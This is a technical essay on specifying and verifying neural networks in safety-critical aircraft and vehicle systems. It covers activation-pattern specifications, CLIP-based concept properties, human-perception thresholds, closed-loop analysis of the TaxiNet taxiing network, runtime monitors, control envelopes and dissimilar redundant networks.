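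Someone also has to validate the set of properties. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the ACAS Xu properties to the engineers who designed the software, who were unusually well qualified to write them. Even so, Property 2 was wrong, and Boniol and colleagues later found several properties that the lookup tables themselves violate.

The formal properties also differ from their descriptions. Property 6 is described as requiring the network to advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The distance condition alone covers about 80% of the input space, but the formal precondition also requires the intruder to be at least 40 degrees off the nose and limits its heading to a range of 0.3 degrees, which leaves 0.05%. Katz and colleagues therefore proved the property for a region about 1,600 times smaller than the description suggests.

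Property 3 has a subtler gap. A heading of −3.12 radians is nearly the same direction as 3.12, because the scale wraps around at π. An intruder on either heading is flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the condition *ψ* ≥ 3.10 includes only one of them. The proof therefore covers intruders that point slightly to one side but not the other. The omission is in the property itself, so a faster verifier would not have revealed it.

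A solver can help with some of the review by searching for inputs that satisfy the preconditions of two properties but have no output acceptable to both. This check doesn't require a network, so engineers can find contradictions before training. Finding omissions is harder. Seshia and colleagues suggest that formal specifications could define coverage goals for testing neural networks, as they do for digital circuits, but write that the kind of coverage needed is still unclear.

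Engineers could also test a set of properties by checking whether it rejects networks known to be bad. Software testers do something similar when they insert errors into a program to see whether their tests detect them. The network that always turns left would have shown that the ACAS Xu set was too weak. But somebody has to think of suitable bad networks, and a set that rejected them all could still be incomplete.

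The most workable measure is probably the list of hazards from the safety assessment. For collision avoidance, the list would include turning towards an intruder and failing to warn in time. Engineers could check that at least one property forbids each hazard. The list is finite, and safety analysts already know how to produce and review one. Each proof would then address an identified hazard, although the properties would still not specify the network completely. Many hazards develop over a series of advisories, though, and ruling those out requires a proof about the network and the aircraft's motion together.

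Engineers can express few useful preconditions on images, which is a problem even before they consider coverage. "Every pixel is darker than 0.02" is a precise condition, and "no runway" is a sensible output for any image that meets it. A verifier might well prove that property, which would be useful if the camera lens were covered. But nobody knows how to write "the image shows a runway in light rain" as a condition on pixels.

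Cordeiro and colleagues say that a specification should cover only the inputs that a network will actually meet, which they call the *data manifold*, but that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. For images, adding properties in this way therefore produces local robustness properties over boxes again.

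Some researchers avoid specifying properties over pixels by putting a second network in front of the one they want to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark has a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark joins this network to a generator, which produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, so engineers can write a precondition in metres and degrees. A proof then covers every image that the generator produces from inputs that meet the precondition. It applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can also produce the images that the camera will take, which the developers have to establish separately.

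## Specifications taken from the trained network or from human perception

Engineers cannot describe every image of a runway by its pixels, but a trained network may respond internally to such images in much the same way. Engineers could then define a region of inputs by that internal response. Geng and colleagues proposed this after finding that boxes around training images covered none of the unseen test images. Other researchers have defined regions by the words that fit an image, or by how much an image can change before people fail to recognise what it shows.

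### Neural activation patterns

In the networks described so far, each unit in a middle layer is either off for a given input, meaning it outputs zero, or on, meaning it outputs a positive number. A *neural activation pattern* lists each unit as on, off or unconstrained. An input follows the pattern if every unit listed as on or off is in the listed state. The set of inputs that follow the pattern can serve as the precondition of an input-output property.

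Geng and colleagues mine a pattern from the training examples of one class, such as all the images of a handwritten 1:

1. They run every example through the network and record which units are on.
2. They calculate, for each unit, the share of examples that turn it on.
3. They list the unit as on if this share is at least *δ*, as off if it is at most 1 − *δ*, and as unconstrained otherwise. The number *δ* has to be above 0.5.
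4. They ask a verifier to prove that the network gives the same class to every input that follows the pattern.

A network with four units can show how this works. Its task is the anti-skid decision at a speed where only the slip *s* matters:

*h*₁ = max(0, *s* − 0.1), *h*₂ = max(0, *s* − 0.25), *h*₃ = max(0, 0.25 − *s*), *h*₄ = max(0, *s* − 0.6),

*f*(*s*) = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ − 0.15.

A positive output means "release the brake", and anything else means "hold". Suppose the training set has ten examples labelled "hold", nine with slips below 0.1 and one with a slip of 0.16.

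| Unit | On when | Examples that turn it on | Entry if *δ* = 1 | Entry if *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *s* > 0.1 | 1 of 10 | Unconstrained | Off |
| *h*₂ | *s* > 0.25 | 0 of 10 | Off | Off |
| *h*₃ | *s* < 0.25 | 10 of 10 | On | On |
| *h*₄ | *s* > 0.6 | 0 of 10 | Off | Off |

With *δ* = 0.9, only slips up to 0.1 follow the pattern, which excludes the example at 0.16. With *δ* = 1, every slip below 0.25 follows it. For those slips, *h*₂ and *h*₄ are zero, *h*₁ is below 0.15 and *h*₃ is above zero, so *f* is negative, which proves that the network holds the brake throughout this range. Nobody had to choose a radius, and the proof was easy because the pattern had already fixed three of the four units. Fixing units also makes large networks easier to verify, because the verifier no longer has to treat "on" and "off" as separate cases for those units.

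### Results on handwritten digits

Geng and colleagues tested patterns on a network from the 2021 verifier competition, which has four layers of 256 units and reads the handwritten digits in MNIST. These are their results for the digit 1:

| *δ* | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
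| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

Lowering *δ* adds conditions, so fewer images follow the pattern. At *δ* = 1 the pattern is too loose, and the verifier found inputs that follow it but the network classifies as another digit. At *δ* = 0.99 the verifier proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1. Geng and colleagues believe this was the first specification for MNIST to cover a substantial share of the test images. The 84% figure is for the digit 1. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the corresponding pattern.

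They also combined patterns with boxes, requiring robustness only for images in a box that also follow the pattern. They chose seven MNIST images for which a verifier had already found counterexamples in the ordinary boxes. With the pattern added, they proved robustness for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the proofs reached a radius of 0.12, ten times the previous one, on three images out of seven. Each proof covered only one wrong class. Since each image has 3,072 inputs, the box has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume, but each proof applies only to the part of the box that follows the pattern. This result required lowering *δ* to 0.9, which makes the pattern stricter. On MNIST, a pattern that strict excluded 89% of the test images of the digit 1.

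### Removing unnecessary conditions

Many conditions in a mined pattern are unnecessary for the proof, and each one may shrink the region. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a 2024 preprint published in revised form in 2025, Geng and colleagues therefore looked for minimal patterns. A pattern is minimal if removing any of its conditions would make the proof fail.

Their most thorough method tries removing the condition on each unit in turn. In the anti-skid network, the pattern for *δ* = 0.9 is off, off, on, off. Removing the condition on *h*₁ extends the region from slips of at most 0.1 to all slips below 0.25, and the proof still works. Removing the condition on *h*₂ changes nothing. Without the condition on *h*₃, a slip of 0.5 follows the pattern but makes the network release the brake, so that condition has to stay. The condition on *h*₄ can also be removed, which leaves a minimal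 pattern whose only condition is that *h*₃ is on. Trying *h*₃ first would have led to a different minimal pattern, whose only condition is that *h*₂ is off.

The 2025 version used the same MNIST network, and Geng and colleagues report these results for three of the digits:

| Digit | Conditions before and after | Test images covered before and after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
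| 0 | 751, 480 | 71.5%, 98.8% | 10⁸ times |
| 1 | 745, 491 | 70.1%, 98.6% | 10⁶ times |
| 4 | 712, 506 | 75.2%, 97.5% | 10⁹ times |

The growth in volume is less dramatic than it looks, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and widening the range allowed for each one by about 2.7% makes a region a billion times larger. The method also estimates the volumes only roughly, by fitting a box around one training example. The share of test images is a better measure, and it rose to nearly 100%.

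The thorough method runs the verifier once for every condition, with a five-minute limit per run, so it could take up to 62 hours for the digit 1. A faster method removes random groups of conditions. For the digit 1, it took 27 runs and left 559 conditions, which covered 93.7% of the test images. On a small network that classifies breast tumours, the thorough method reduced one pattern from 102 conditions to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data from 81% to 95%.

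Geng and colleagues also tried VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 units in the layers they studied. No verifier could handle patterns of that size, so they used adversarial examples to estimate which units mattered. The estimated patterns excluded every adversarial example in their test, 100 for each image, but there is no proof that they exclude all others.

### Properties stated in words

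An engineer can't tell from a pattern with 491 conditions what the image has to show. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) propose a specification language whose properties refer to things people can recognise. For example, one property might require wheels to be more strongly present in the image than ears if the network answers "truck". Another might require the network to answer "truck" or "car" if an image contains metal and wheels but no ears.

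Mangal and colleagues give such words a meaning that a computer can check by using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with their captions. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of 512 numbers, and its training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The cosine of the angle between the lists measures their similarity. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with "wheels" in the direction (1, 0) and "ears" in the direction (0, 1). An image at (3, 1) would score 0.95 for wheels and 0.32 for ears, so wheels would be the stronger concept.

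The network under test was ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 classifier. Like CLIP, it turns each image into 512 numbers, and its final layer uses them to compute a score for each class. Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear conversion from ResNet18's numbers to CLIP's. The verifier then has to analyse only the final layer and the conversion, not the millions of weights that process the pixels. Each check took a few seconds.

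The study used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, in which people had marked 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and tails. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images for that class had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 properties for trucks, such as "wheels over wings", and 522 across all ten classes. Nearly all the truck properties held for a high proportion of the test photographs of trucks, except those involving text.

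The proofs went less well. The verifier needs a region to check, and nobody can define the set of realistic images, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the *data manifold*. Mangal and colleagues instead used the range of each of the 512 numbers over the images that ResNet18 assigned to a class, and then tried narrower ranges. They concluded that the properties hold only in small regions, much as local robustness does. Three of the regions satisfied every property, but each was a single point.

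### Consistency without correctness

The proof about the anti-skid network is valid, but the specification it establishes is wrong. The original rule was to release the brake whenever the slip exceeds 0.2, but the network releases it only above 0.25. All ten examples were correctly labelled, but none had a slip between 0.2 and 0.25, so training produced the wrong threshold. The mined pattern has the same threshold because it describes the same units. A wheel with a slip of 0.22 matches the pattern for "hold", and the verifier proves that the network will hold the brake.

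We can see this mistake because the rule can be written in one line. Nobody has such a rule for images, so the same mistake can go unnoticed. If a detector has learned from wrong labels to ignore runways under snow, the pattern for "no runway" will probably include the units that cause this error, and the proof may well succeed. A skin-lesion network that relies on surgical ink could likewise have a verified pattern for cancer that depends on ink.

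A more basic problem is that both the precondition and the postcondition describe the network, the first its units and the second its output. Geng and colleagues call the pattern for the digit 1, to some extent, a "reasonable machine-checkable definition" of that digit. But the proof shows only that the network answers "1" when certain units are on or off, not that the image contains a 1. The evidence connecting the pattern to real digits is the 959 labelled test images of a 1 that follow it. Developers can get that evidence more directly by running all 1,135 test images of a 1 through the network and counting the correct answers. The count will be at least 959, because the network is right on every image of a 1 that follows the verified pattern.

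Patterns also cannot serve as requirements in the usual sense. Nobody can write one before the network exists, and it becomes meaningless when the developers retrain, because the 17th unit may then respond to something else. Two suppliers could not build to the same pattern. Similarly, DO-178C has testers derive tests from requirements rather than code, because tests derived from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does.

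Using a second model helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning each concept has in the model. In one of their examples, CLIP on its own correctly classifies a photograph of an aeroplane, but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. When they convert ResNet18's representation of the photograph into CLIP's, the result is also closest to "ship". The conversion preserves the error, so a property such as "if the network answers 'ship', the features of ships are stronger than those of animals" could easily hold for this photograph even though it shows an aeroplane.

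### The reply, and what independent validation would require

Defenders of these methods can answer that neither relies on the network alone. Geng and colleagues mined their patterns from examples that people had labelled, and used unseen test images to measure how well each pattern matched its class. Mangal and colleagues checked their concepts on test photographs before attempting any proofs. People also make mistakes when they write specifications themselves, as in Property 2 for ACAS Xu.

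Consistency is also useful. A verified pattern rules out adversarial examples throughout a large region of inputs. In flight, the aircraft's software could check with little computation whether a new image follows the pattern for the network's answer, and raise a warning if it does not. A second model also sometimes exposes an error, as CLIP did when it recognised the aeroplane from the original photograph.

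This is a good defence of the methods as tools for finding faults and monitoring a network. As evidence of correctness, though, they still depend on labelled test images, with all their limits. In the 2023 study, 24 test images followed the *δ* = 0.99 pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues show several such images, mostly from the looser patterns, and argue that the labels are wrong. They may be right, but the pattern cannot show whether they are, because it comes from the network whose answer is in dispute.

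To validate such a specification independently, developers would need correct answers from a source that influenced neither the network nor its training labels. For the "weak left" advisory of ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues show a minimal pattern that enlarges the proved area from 21% to 54% in one head-on encounter. Developers could look up that area's grid points in the original table and check whether "weak left" is correct there. For runway images, they could check the specification against the surveyed positions of the runway corners.

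Developers would have to check for two kinds of error. Some images of a runway will not follow the pattern for "runway", so the specification does not cover them. Other images may follow the pattern without showing a runway, and these are more dangerous because the proof then guarantees a wrong answer. If 300 independent images follow the pattern and all show a runway, the rule of three would support an upper limit of 1% on the rate of this second error. Developers should also search deliberately for images of taxiways and straight roads that follow the pattern.

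To check concepts, people who have not seen the model's output could mark what each image contains, and developers could compare those marks with the model's scores for each image. The RIVAL10 dataset already includes such marks. Mangal and colleagues used them to decide which attributes belong to each class, but they validated the concepts by class. This would not reveal a model that predicts wheels for every truck image, including those where the wheels are out of sight.

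### Changes that people tolerate

A requirement based on measurements of people need not depend on any network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the idea that a change to an image should not affect a vision system if it does not affect a person. They measured how far people can tolerate eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness.

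Instead of pixel distance, they used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of an image's visible information survives an alteration. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF,

or zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. One version of a car photograph in their work has a Δ of 0.507 and another has 0.985.

About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of images, and five people judged each image. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δ, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They set the threshold at the value of Δ where people's accuracy became significantly lower than on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost.

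The requirement is then that a network be at least as accurate on frosted images with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the image is changed, so it needs no labels. Its threshold for frost is 0.91. Engineers can write both requirements before anyone trains a network and apply them to any supplier's product.

To test a network, Hu and colleagues draw batches of images, alter them at random within the threshold and compare the two accuracies. The network passes if

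gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0,

where the gap is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the altered images. This is meant to give 95% confidence that the true gap is not above zero. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.61 points, so the left side is about 1.45 and the network fails.

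None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because of how the test was designed. With a standard deviation of 0.61 points, a network would have to be one point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals to pass. ResNet-50 was within half a point of perfect accuracy on the originals, so at that level of uncertainty it could not have passed even with no mistakes on the noisy images. Larger batches would make the test fairer. Other failures were clearly real. For example, one network's accuracy on small photographs fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

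The thresholds apply only to the task and the kind of images that people saw. For the smaller, blurrier photographs of CIFAR-10, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. An aircraft maker would have to repeat the experiment with images of runways, probably with pilots, and decide how long to show each image. Showing it for a fifth of a second makes the comparison with a machine fairer. But a pilot on approach has longer to look and could presumably recognise a runway through heavier frost, so thresholds from brief glances may be too lenient.

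Like local robustness, the method extends labelled examples to nearby inputs, so it cannot cover a kind of runway that is missing from the original images. It also limits only an average, as performance targets do.

Human performance is not necessarily a safe standard either. If fog is so thick that people can no longer recognise the runway, a requirement based on human perception no longer constrains the network, which might report a runway in the wrong place. Safety analysts would have to decide what the aircraft should do in that case, which depends on what else on board can detect the error.

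## Requirements on the system around the network

Nobody can list all the images that show an aircraft 1.2 metres to the right of a taxiway's centreline, or specify in terms of pixels what a network that estimates this offset should do. But engineers can easily write a complete requirement for the whole system, such as "the aircraft shall stay on the taxiway". Surveyors can measure the aircraft's position, and every position either meets the requirement or does not. If engineers could prove that the system meets this requirement, they might need to know much less about the network.

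Researchers have tested this idea on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image. This is called a closed loop, because each output affects the next input. The system's two safety requirements are that the aircraft shall never be more than 8 metres from the centreline and that its heading shall never differ from the centreline by more than 35 degrees.

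### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed this loop without looking inside the network. They divided the aircraft's heading into three ranges and its position into five. Then they ran 11,108 images with known positions through TaxiNet and counted its mistakes. These are the results for heading:

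| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the analysis, these percentages replace the camera and the network. Whenever the model aircraft points straight ahead, the controller receives "left" with a probability of 30.4%. A simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next position, and a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft will break either requirement within a given number of steps. One 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

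The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With the published error rates, the controller turns it right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network reads "straight" as "left". The aircraft is then to the right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the controller turns it right again with a probability of 3.7%, mainly when the network reads the heading as left and the position as central. This second turn takes the aircraft past 35 degrees, so the probability of breaking the heading requirement this way is about 1%.

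This is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because the ranges are so coarse that one command moves the model aircraft through a whole range. But the analysis shows which mistakes matter. Confusing "left of centre" with "far left of centre" is harmless, because the controller gives the same command for both.

The percentages are reliable only if the images are representative and conditions do not change over time, as Păsăreanu and colleagues assume. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the answer "right", so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, the data show only that its rate is probably below 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but they left out any mistake they had not observed. The calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

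In the model, each mistake is also independent of the one before, whereas consecutive images of a taxiway look much alike. As an invented example, suppose that a network misreads 10% of images in bright light and 40% in dim light, and that half of all taxiing happens in each. The overall error rate is then 25%, and if mistakes were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 1 in a million. But the light seldom changes within ten images, so the true probability is closer to half of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 19,000.

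*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with this particular problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and building a separate error model for each. Someone has to identify lighting as a factor first, and worn paint or a wet surface might also link mistakes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step in which developers check a guarantee against data from the setting where they will deploy the system. This can reveal that the error rates have changed if the new data include the conditions that changed them.

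Closed-loop analysis therefore removes the need to specify the right output for every image, but it still depends on the assumption that the network will make mistakes on images in service at the measured rates. Developers need the same evidence for this assumption as for a performance target.

### Deriving a condition on the outputs

One can also start from the system requirement and ask which outputs it can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet in four steps:

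1. They check that the aircraft stays safe if the network is always right. A failure here would be a fault in the controller.
2. They let the network output anything at any time and find every way in which the aircraft can break a requirement.
3. They trace each violation back to the last output that could have prevented it, and forbid that output in that situation.
4. They keep everything else.

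The result is the *weakest assumption*, the loosest condition on the outputs that still guarantees safety. Within the model, a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it meets this condition.

The smallest version divides both position and heading into three ranges, with boundaries at about 2.7 metres and 11.7 degrees either side of the centreline. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right and pointing 20 degrees further right, only a left turn will keep it safe. Three of the nine outputs produce one: "right of centre, pointing right", "right of centre, pointing straight" and "central, pointing right". The network can therefore be wrong by one range about either the position or the heading, but not both.

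The model aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading, which makes 63 pairs of situation and output. By a count based on the published conditions, 39 of these pairs are acceptable. If the network had to give the exact answer, only seven would be acceptable.

This condition completely specifies the network's output in the modelled situations. Engineers don't have to describe any images, because the condition applies to every image taken from a given position, in any weather. Like the requirement based on surveyed runway corners, the condition uses information that the network doesn't have. The project's industrial partner is using such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

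Păsăreanu and colleagues, however, consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network meets the condition, because nobody can model the camera and everything it might see. Developers can test the network instead. If mistakes in position and heading are independent, the error rates published in this study imply that TaxiNet gives an acceptable output about 97% of the time when the aircraft is on the left and pointing left, but only 74% of the time when it is on the right and pointing right.

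### Enforcing the condition while the aircraft moves

If developers cannot prove that the network meets the condition, they can add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks the outputs during operation and stops the aircraft before a dangerous output takes effect. The aircraft's true position may not be available then, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derived a second condition that refers only to the sequence of outputs. The resulting monitor has seven states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. When they divided the position into 101 ranges, the monitor had 301 states, the model had 92,709, and the derivation took 82 seconds.

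PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either requirement when the monitor is running. This guarantee does not depend on how accurate the network is, which is surprising because the network is the monitor's only source of information about the aircraft's position.

The monitor can work out where the aircraft is from the commands alone because, in the model of the aircraft, the starting position is fixed, each output leads to a known command, and each command always has the same effect. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or an underinflated tyre would gradually make this calculation wrong, and correcting for such drift is one reason to have a camera. The method can handle uncertain motion, but a monitor would then have to forbid more sequences of outputs. Păsăreanu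 and colleagues acknowledge that in some systems no condition on the outputs alone can guarantee safety.

With this monitor, safety depends on an assumption about the aircraft's motion instead of one about the network. This is progress because engineers know how to test and improve models of motion, but the model in the study is too simple to rely on.

The network's mistakes also cause unnecessary stops. With the same error rates, the monitor would stop the aircraft within its first two decisions about 8% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An airport could not operate with aircraft that keep stopping on its taxiways, so the developers would still need a performance requirement for the network.

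### Proofs with a control envelope

A stronger result is possible for a network that controls a vehicle from a few physical measurements. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) combines two kinds of proof. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for reasoning about systems in which a program controls continuous motion. Engineers use it to define a *control envelope*, the set of safe actions in each situation, and to prove that a vehicle stays safe as long as its controller chooses from those actions. This proof doesn't involve the network's weights. A neural network verifier then checks that the network always chooses an action in the envelope, without having to reason about the laws of motion.

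Their running example is a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let *p* be the gap between the cars, *c* the speed at which the rear car is closing in, and *B* its maximum braking. The rear car can still avoid a collision if

*p* ≥ *c*²/(2*B*).

As an invented example, suppose that *B* is 5 metres per second squared, *c* is 10 metres per second, and the controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The car needs a gap of 10 metres, plus another metre if it holds its speed until the next decision. The envelope therefore allows the car to hold its speed at a gap of 12 metres but requires it to brake at 10.5 metres.

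Any action in the envelope leaves enough room to brake at the next decision, so if the inequality is true at the start, it stays true for a journey of any length. The property to verify is that the network's output lies in the envelope whenever the inequality holds. This property covers every situation from which the car can still avoid a collision. It also follows from the proof about the car, so nobody has to judge whether it is strong enough, as people had to with the ten ACAS Xu properties.

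The squared speed is a problem because most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues bound each curve with straight lines, run an ordinary verifier, and check any violation it finds against the exact formula. They tried four other verification tools on 0.009% of the possible situations in the cruise-control problem. Only one succeeded, and it proved safety for just 0.1 seconds of driving. The new method covered every situation, for driving of any duration, in about two minutes.

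They applied it to three kinds of system:

- **Cruise control.** The larger of two networks chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs, and some of these led to simulated crashes. After two rounds of extra training on the unsafe regions, the method proved the network safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over.
- **Steering an airship in wind.** The network performed very well in trials, but the analysis showed it to be unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts.
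- **Vertical collision avoidance.** They checked eight of the VCAS networks, each for a different previous advisory, against intruders in level flight. Two were safe and six were not.

In one of the unsafe VCAS cases, the system had issued an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then issued one to descend at that rate. Six seconds later, the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The two proofs of safety do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less thorough search found violations in both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

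When such a proof succeeds, engineers need no further assumption about the network's decisions. They still assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed, that the brakes deliver *B*, and that the measurements of *p* and *c* are correct. These networks take a few numbers as input, and the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified has 270 units.

If a camera and a second network measured the gap, engineers could add a margin to allow for errors in the estimate. For example, if the estimate could be up to 2 metres too high, the controller could hold its speed only when the estimate is above 13 metres instead of 11. The camera network would then be required never to overestimate the gap by more than 2 metres. This requirement is much simpler than "measure the gap correctly", but verifying it still means knowing how the network responds to every image it might receive.

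### Monitors with their own sensors

A system can avoid relying on the camera if the monitor has another source of information and a safe fallback. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline when a simple braking function takes over. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres, having moved 4.3 metres further from the centreline. To keep the aircraft within the 8-metre limit, the monitor must therefore trigger braking before the aircraft is 3.7 metres from the centreline.

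A satellite receiver accurate to within a metre could trigger the brakes at 2.7 metres even if it were too coarse to steer by, because checking that the aircraft is roughly in the middle is easier than measuring its exact position. The engineers would have to validate the receiver's accuracy, the braking rate, and the trigger distance for every speed and heading, but none of these requirements concerns the network, so the gap in the network's specification no longer matters for this hazard.

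Few functions have a simple, safe fallback. An aircraft about to touch down cannot just stop, and a warning system has no obvious fallback if it misses a danger. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines this kind of runtime protection and plans for what an aircraft should do when something goes wrong. It still recommends new AI-specific standards and further research on real-time monitoring.

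A monitor without its own sensor has to check the network's answer using the same image the network used. In the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules about the activity of TaxiNet's units to reject images that it was likely to misread. The rules accepted 82% of the images. Among these, the share of correct answers rose modestly, from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. If the rules reject an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. If the limit is ten and rejections are independent, the probability of giving up at any one decision is about 3 in 100 million. The real probability is likely to be higher, because glare that causes one rejection will probably cause the next nine as well.

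### Two dissimilar networks

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, showed how a level D system with a single network could meet the existing standards. They propose writing ordinary textual requirements for the function and treating the trained network as the low-level requirements for the code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage at level D, so developers don't have to trace the weights to anything or explain what 100% structural coverage means. They can do the testing that is still required, which checks the finished software against the textual requirements.

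Dmitriev and colleagues decided against supplying the weights as a parameter data item, because the standard would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from that file. Their argument for level D seems sound, but it does not make the network better specified. The standard requires less at this level because a failure would do less harm.

For level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, used two networks. Their system reads airport signs from a camera image. It could alert the crew, or brake automatically, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. The two networks differ in several ways:

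| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places to look |
| Layers in the core | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

The requirements also call for different hardware, developers and verifiers for each network. A monitor compares the two networks' answers and marks the output as invalid if they disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that this arrangement allows each network to be at level D while the system as a whole is at level C.

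The monitor counts the two networks as agreeing if they identify the same sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.32. Two boxes of the same size can meet it even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this value from how often the networks disagreed on test images, so that the output would be valid more than 95% of the time. This is a sensible way to prevent needless interruptions, but it does not show how large an error in the sign's position would be safe. Safety analysts would have to establish that from how the aircraft uses the position.

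A comparison also can't expose a mistake that both networks make. If each fails on one image in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of images are difficult, that each network fails on 10% of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on one image in 1,000, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. In general, if *θ* is the probability that each network fails under given conditions, and *p* is its average, the probability that both fail is

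*p*² + the variance of *θ*,

provided that the failures are independent once the conditions are fixed. The more the difficulty varies from one set of conditions to another, the less a second network helps.

The sign classifier's networks have separate images but share one set of written data requirements. These specify images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. If nobody thought to require signs partly buried in snow, both sets of images may lack them. Both simulators might also draw signs more cleanly than they look in reality. If both networks miss a sign, the system detects no disagreement and the crew get no warning.

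Developers could test for shared failures directly, but showing that both networks fail together on no more than one image in a million takes about 3 million images without such a failure, as many as a single network would need to meet the same target. A second network reduces the testing needed only if developers have another reason to believe the failures are independent. Using different simulators and programming languages makes independence more plausible but doesn't quantify it.

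### Recording the assumptions

A safety case is the argument that a system is safe, together with the evidence for it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for writing one for a machine learning component. The method has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, each with a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process.

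The main claim in an AMLAS safety case is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment. The template includes an explicit assumption, A1.1, that those requirements are correct. Their justification belongs in the safety case for the whole system. For TaxiNet, A1.1 would cover how the acceptable outputs were derived from the 8-metre limit, including the assumption that a steering command always has the same effect. A reviewer who read only the network's safety case might find nothing wrong with it, even though the motion model was too simple.

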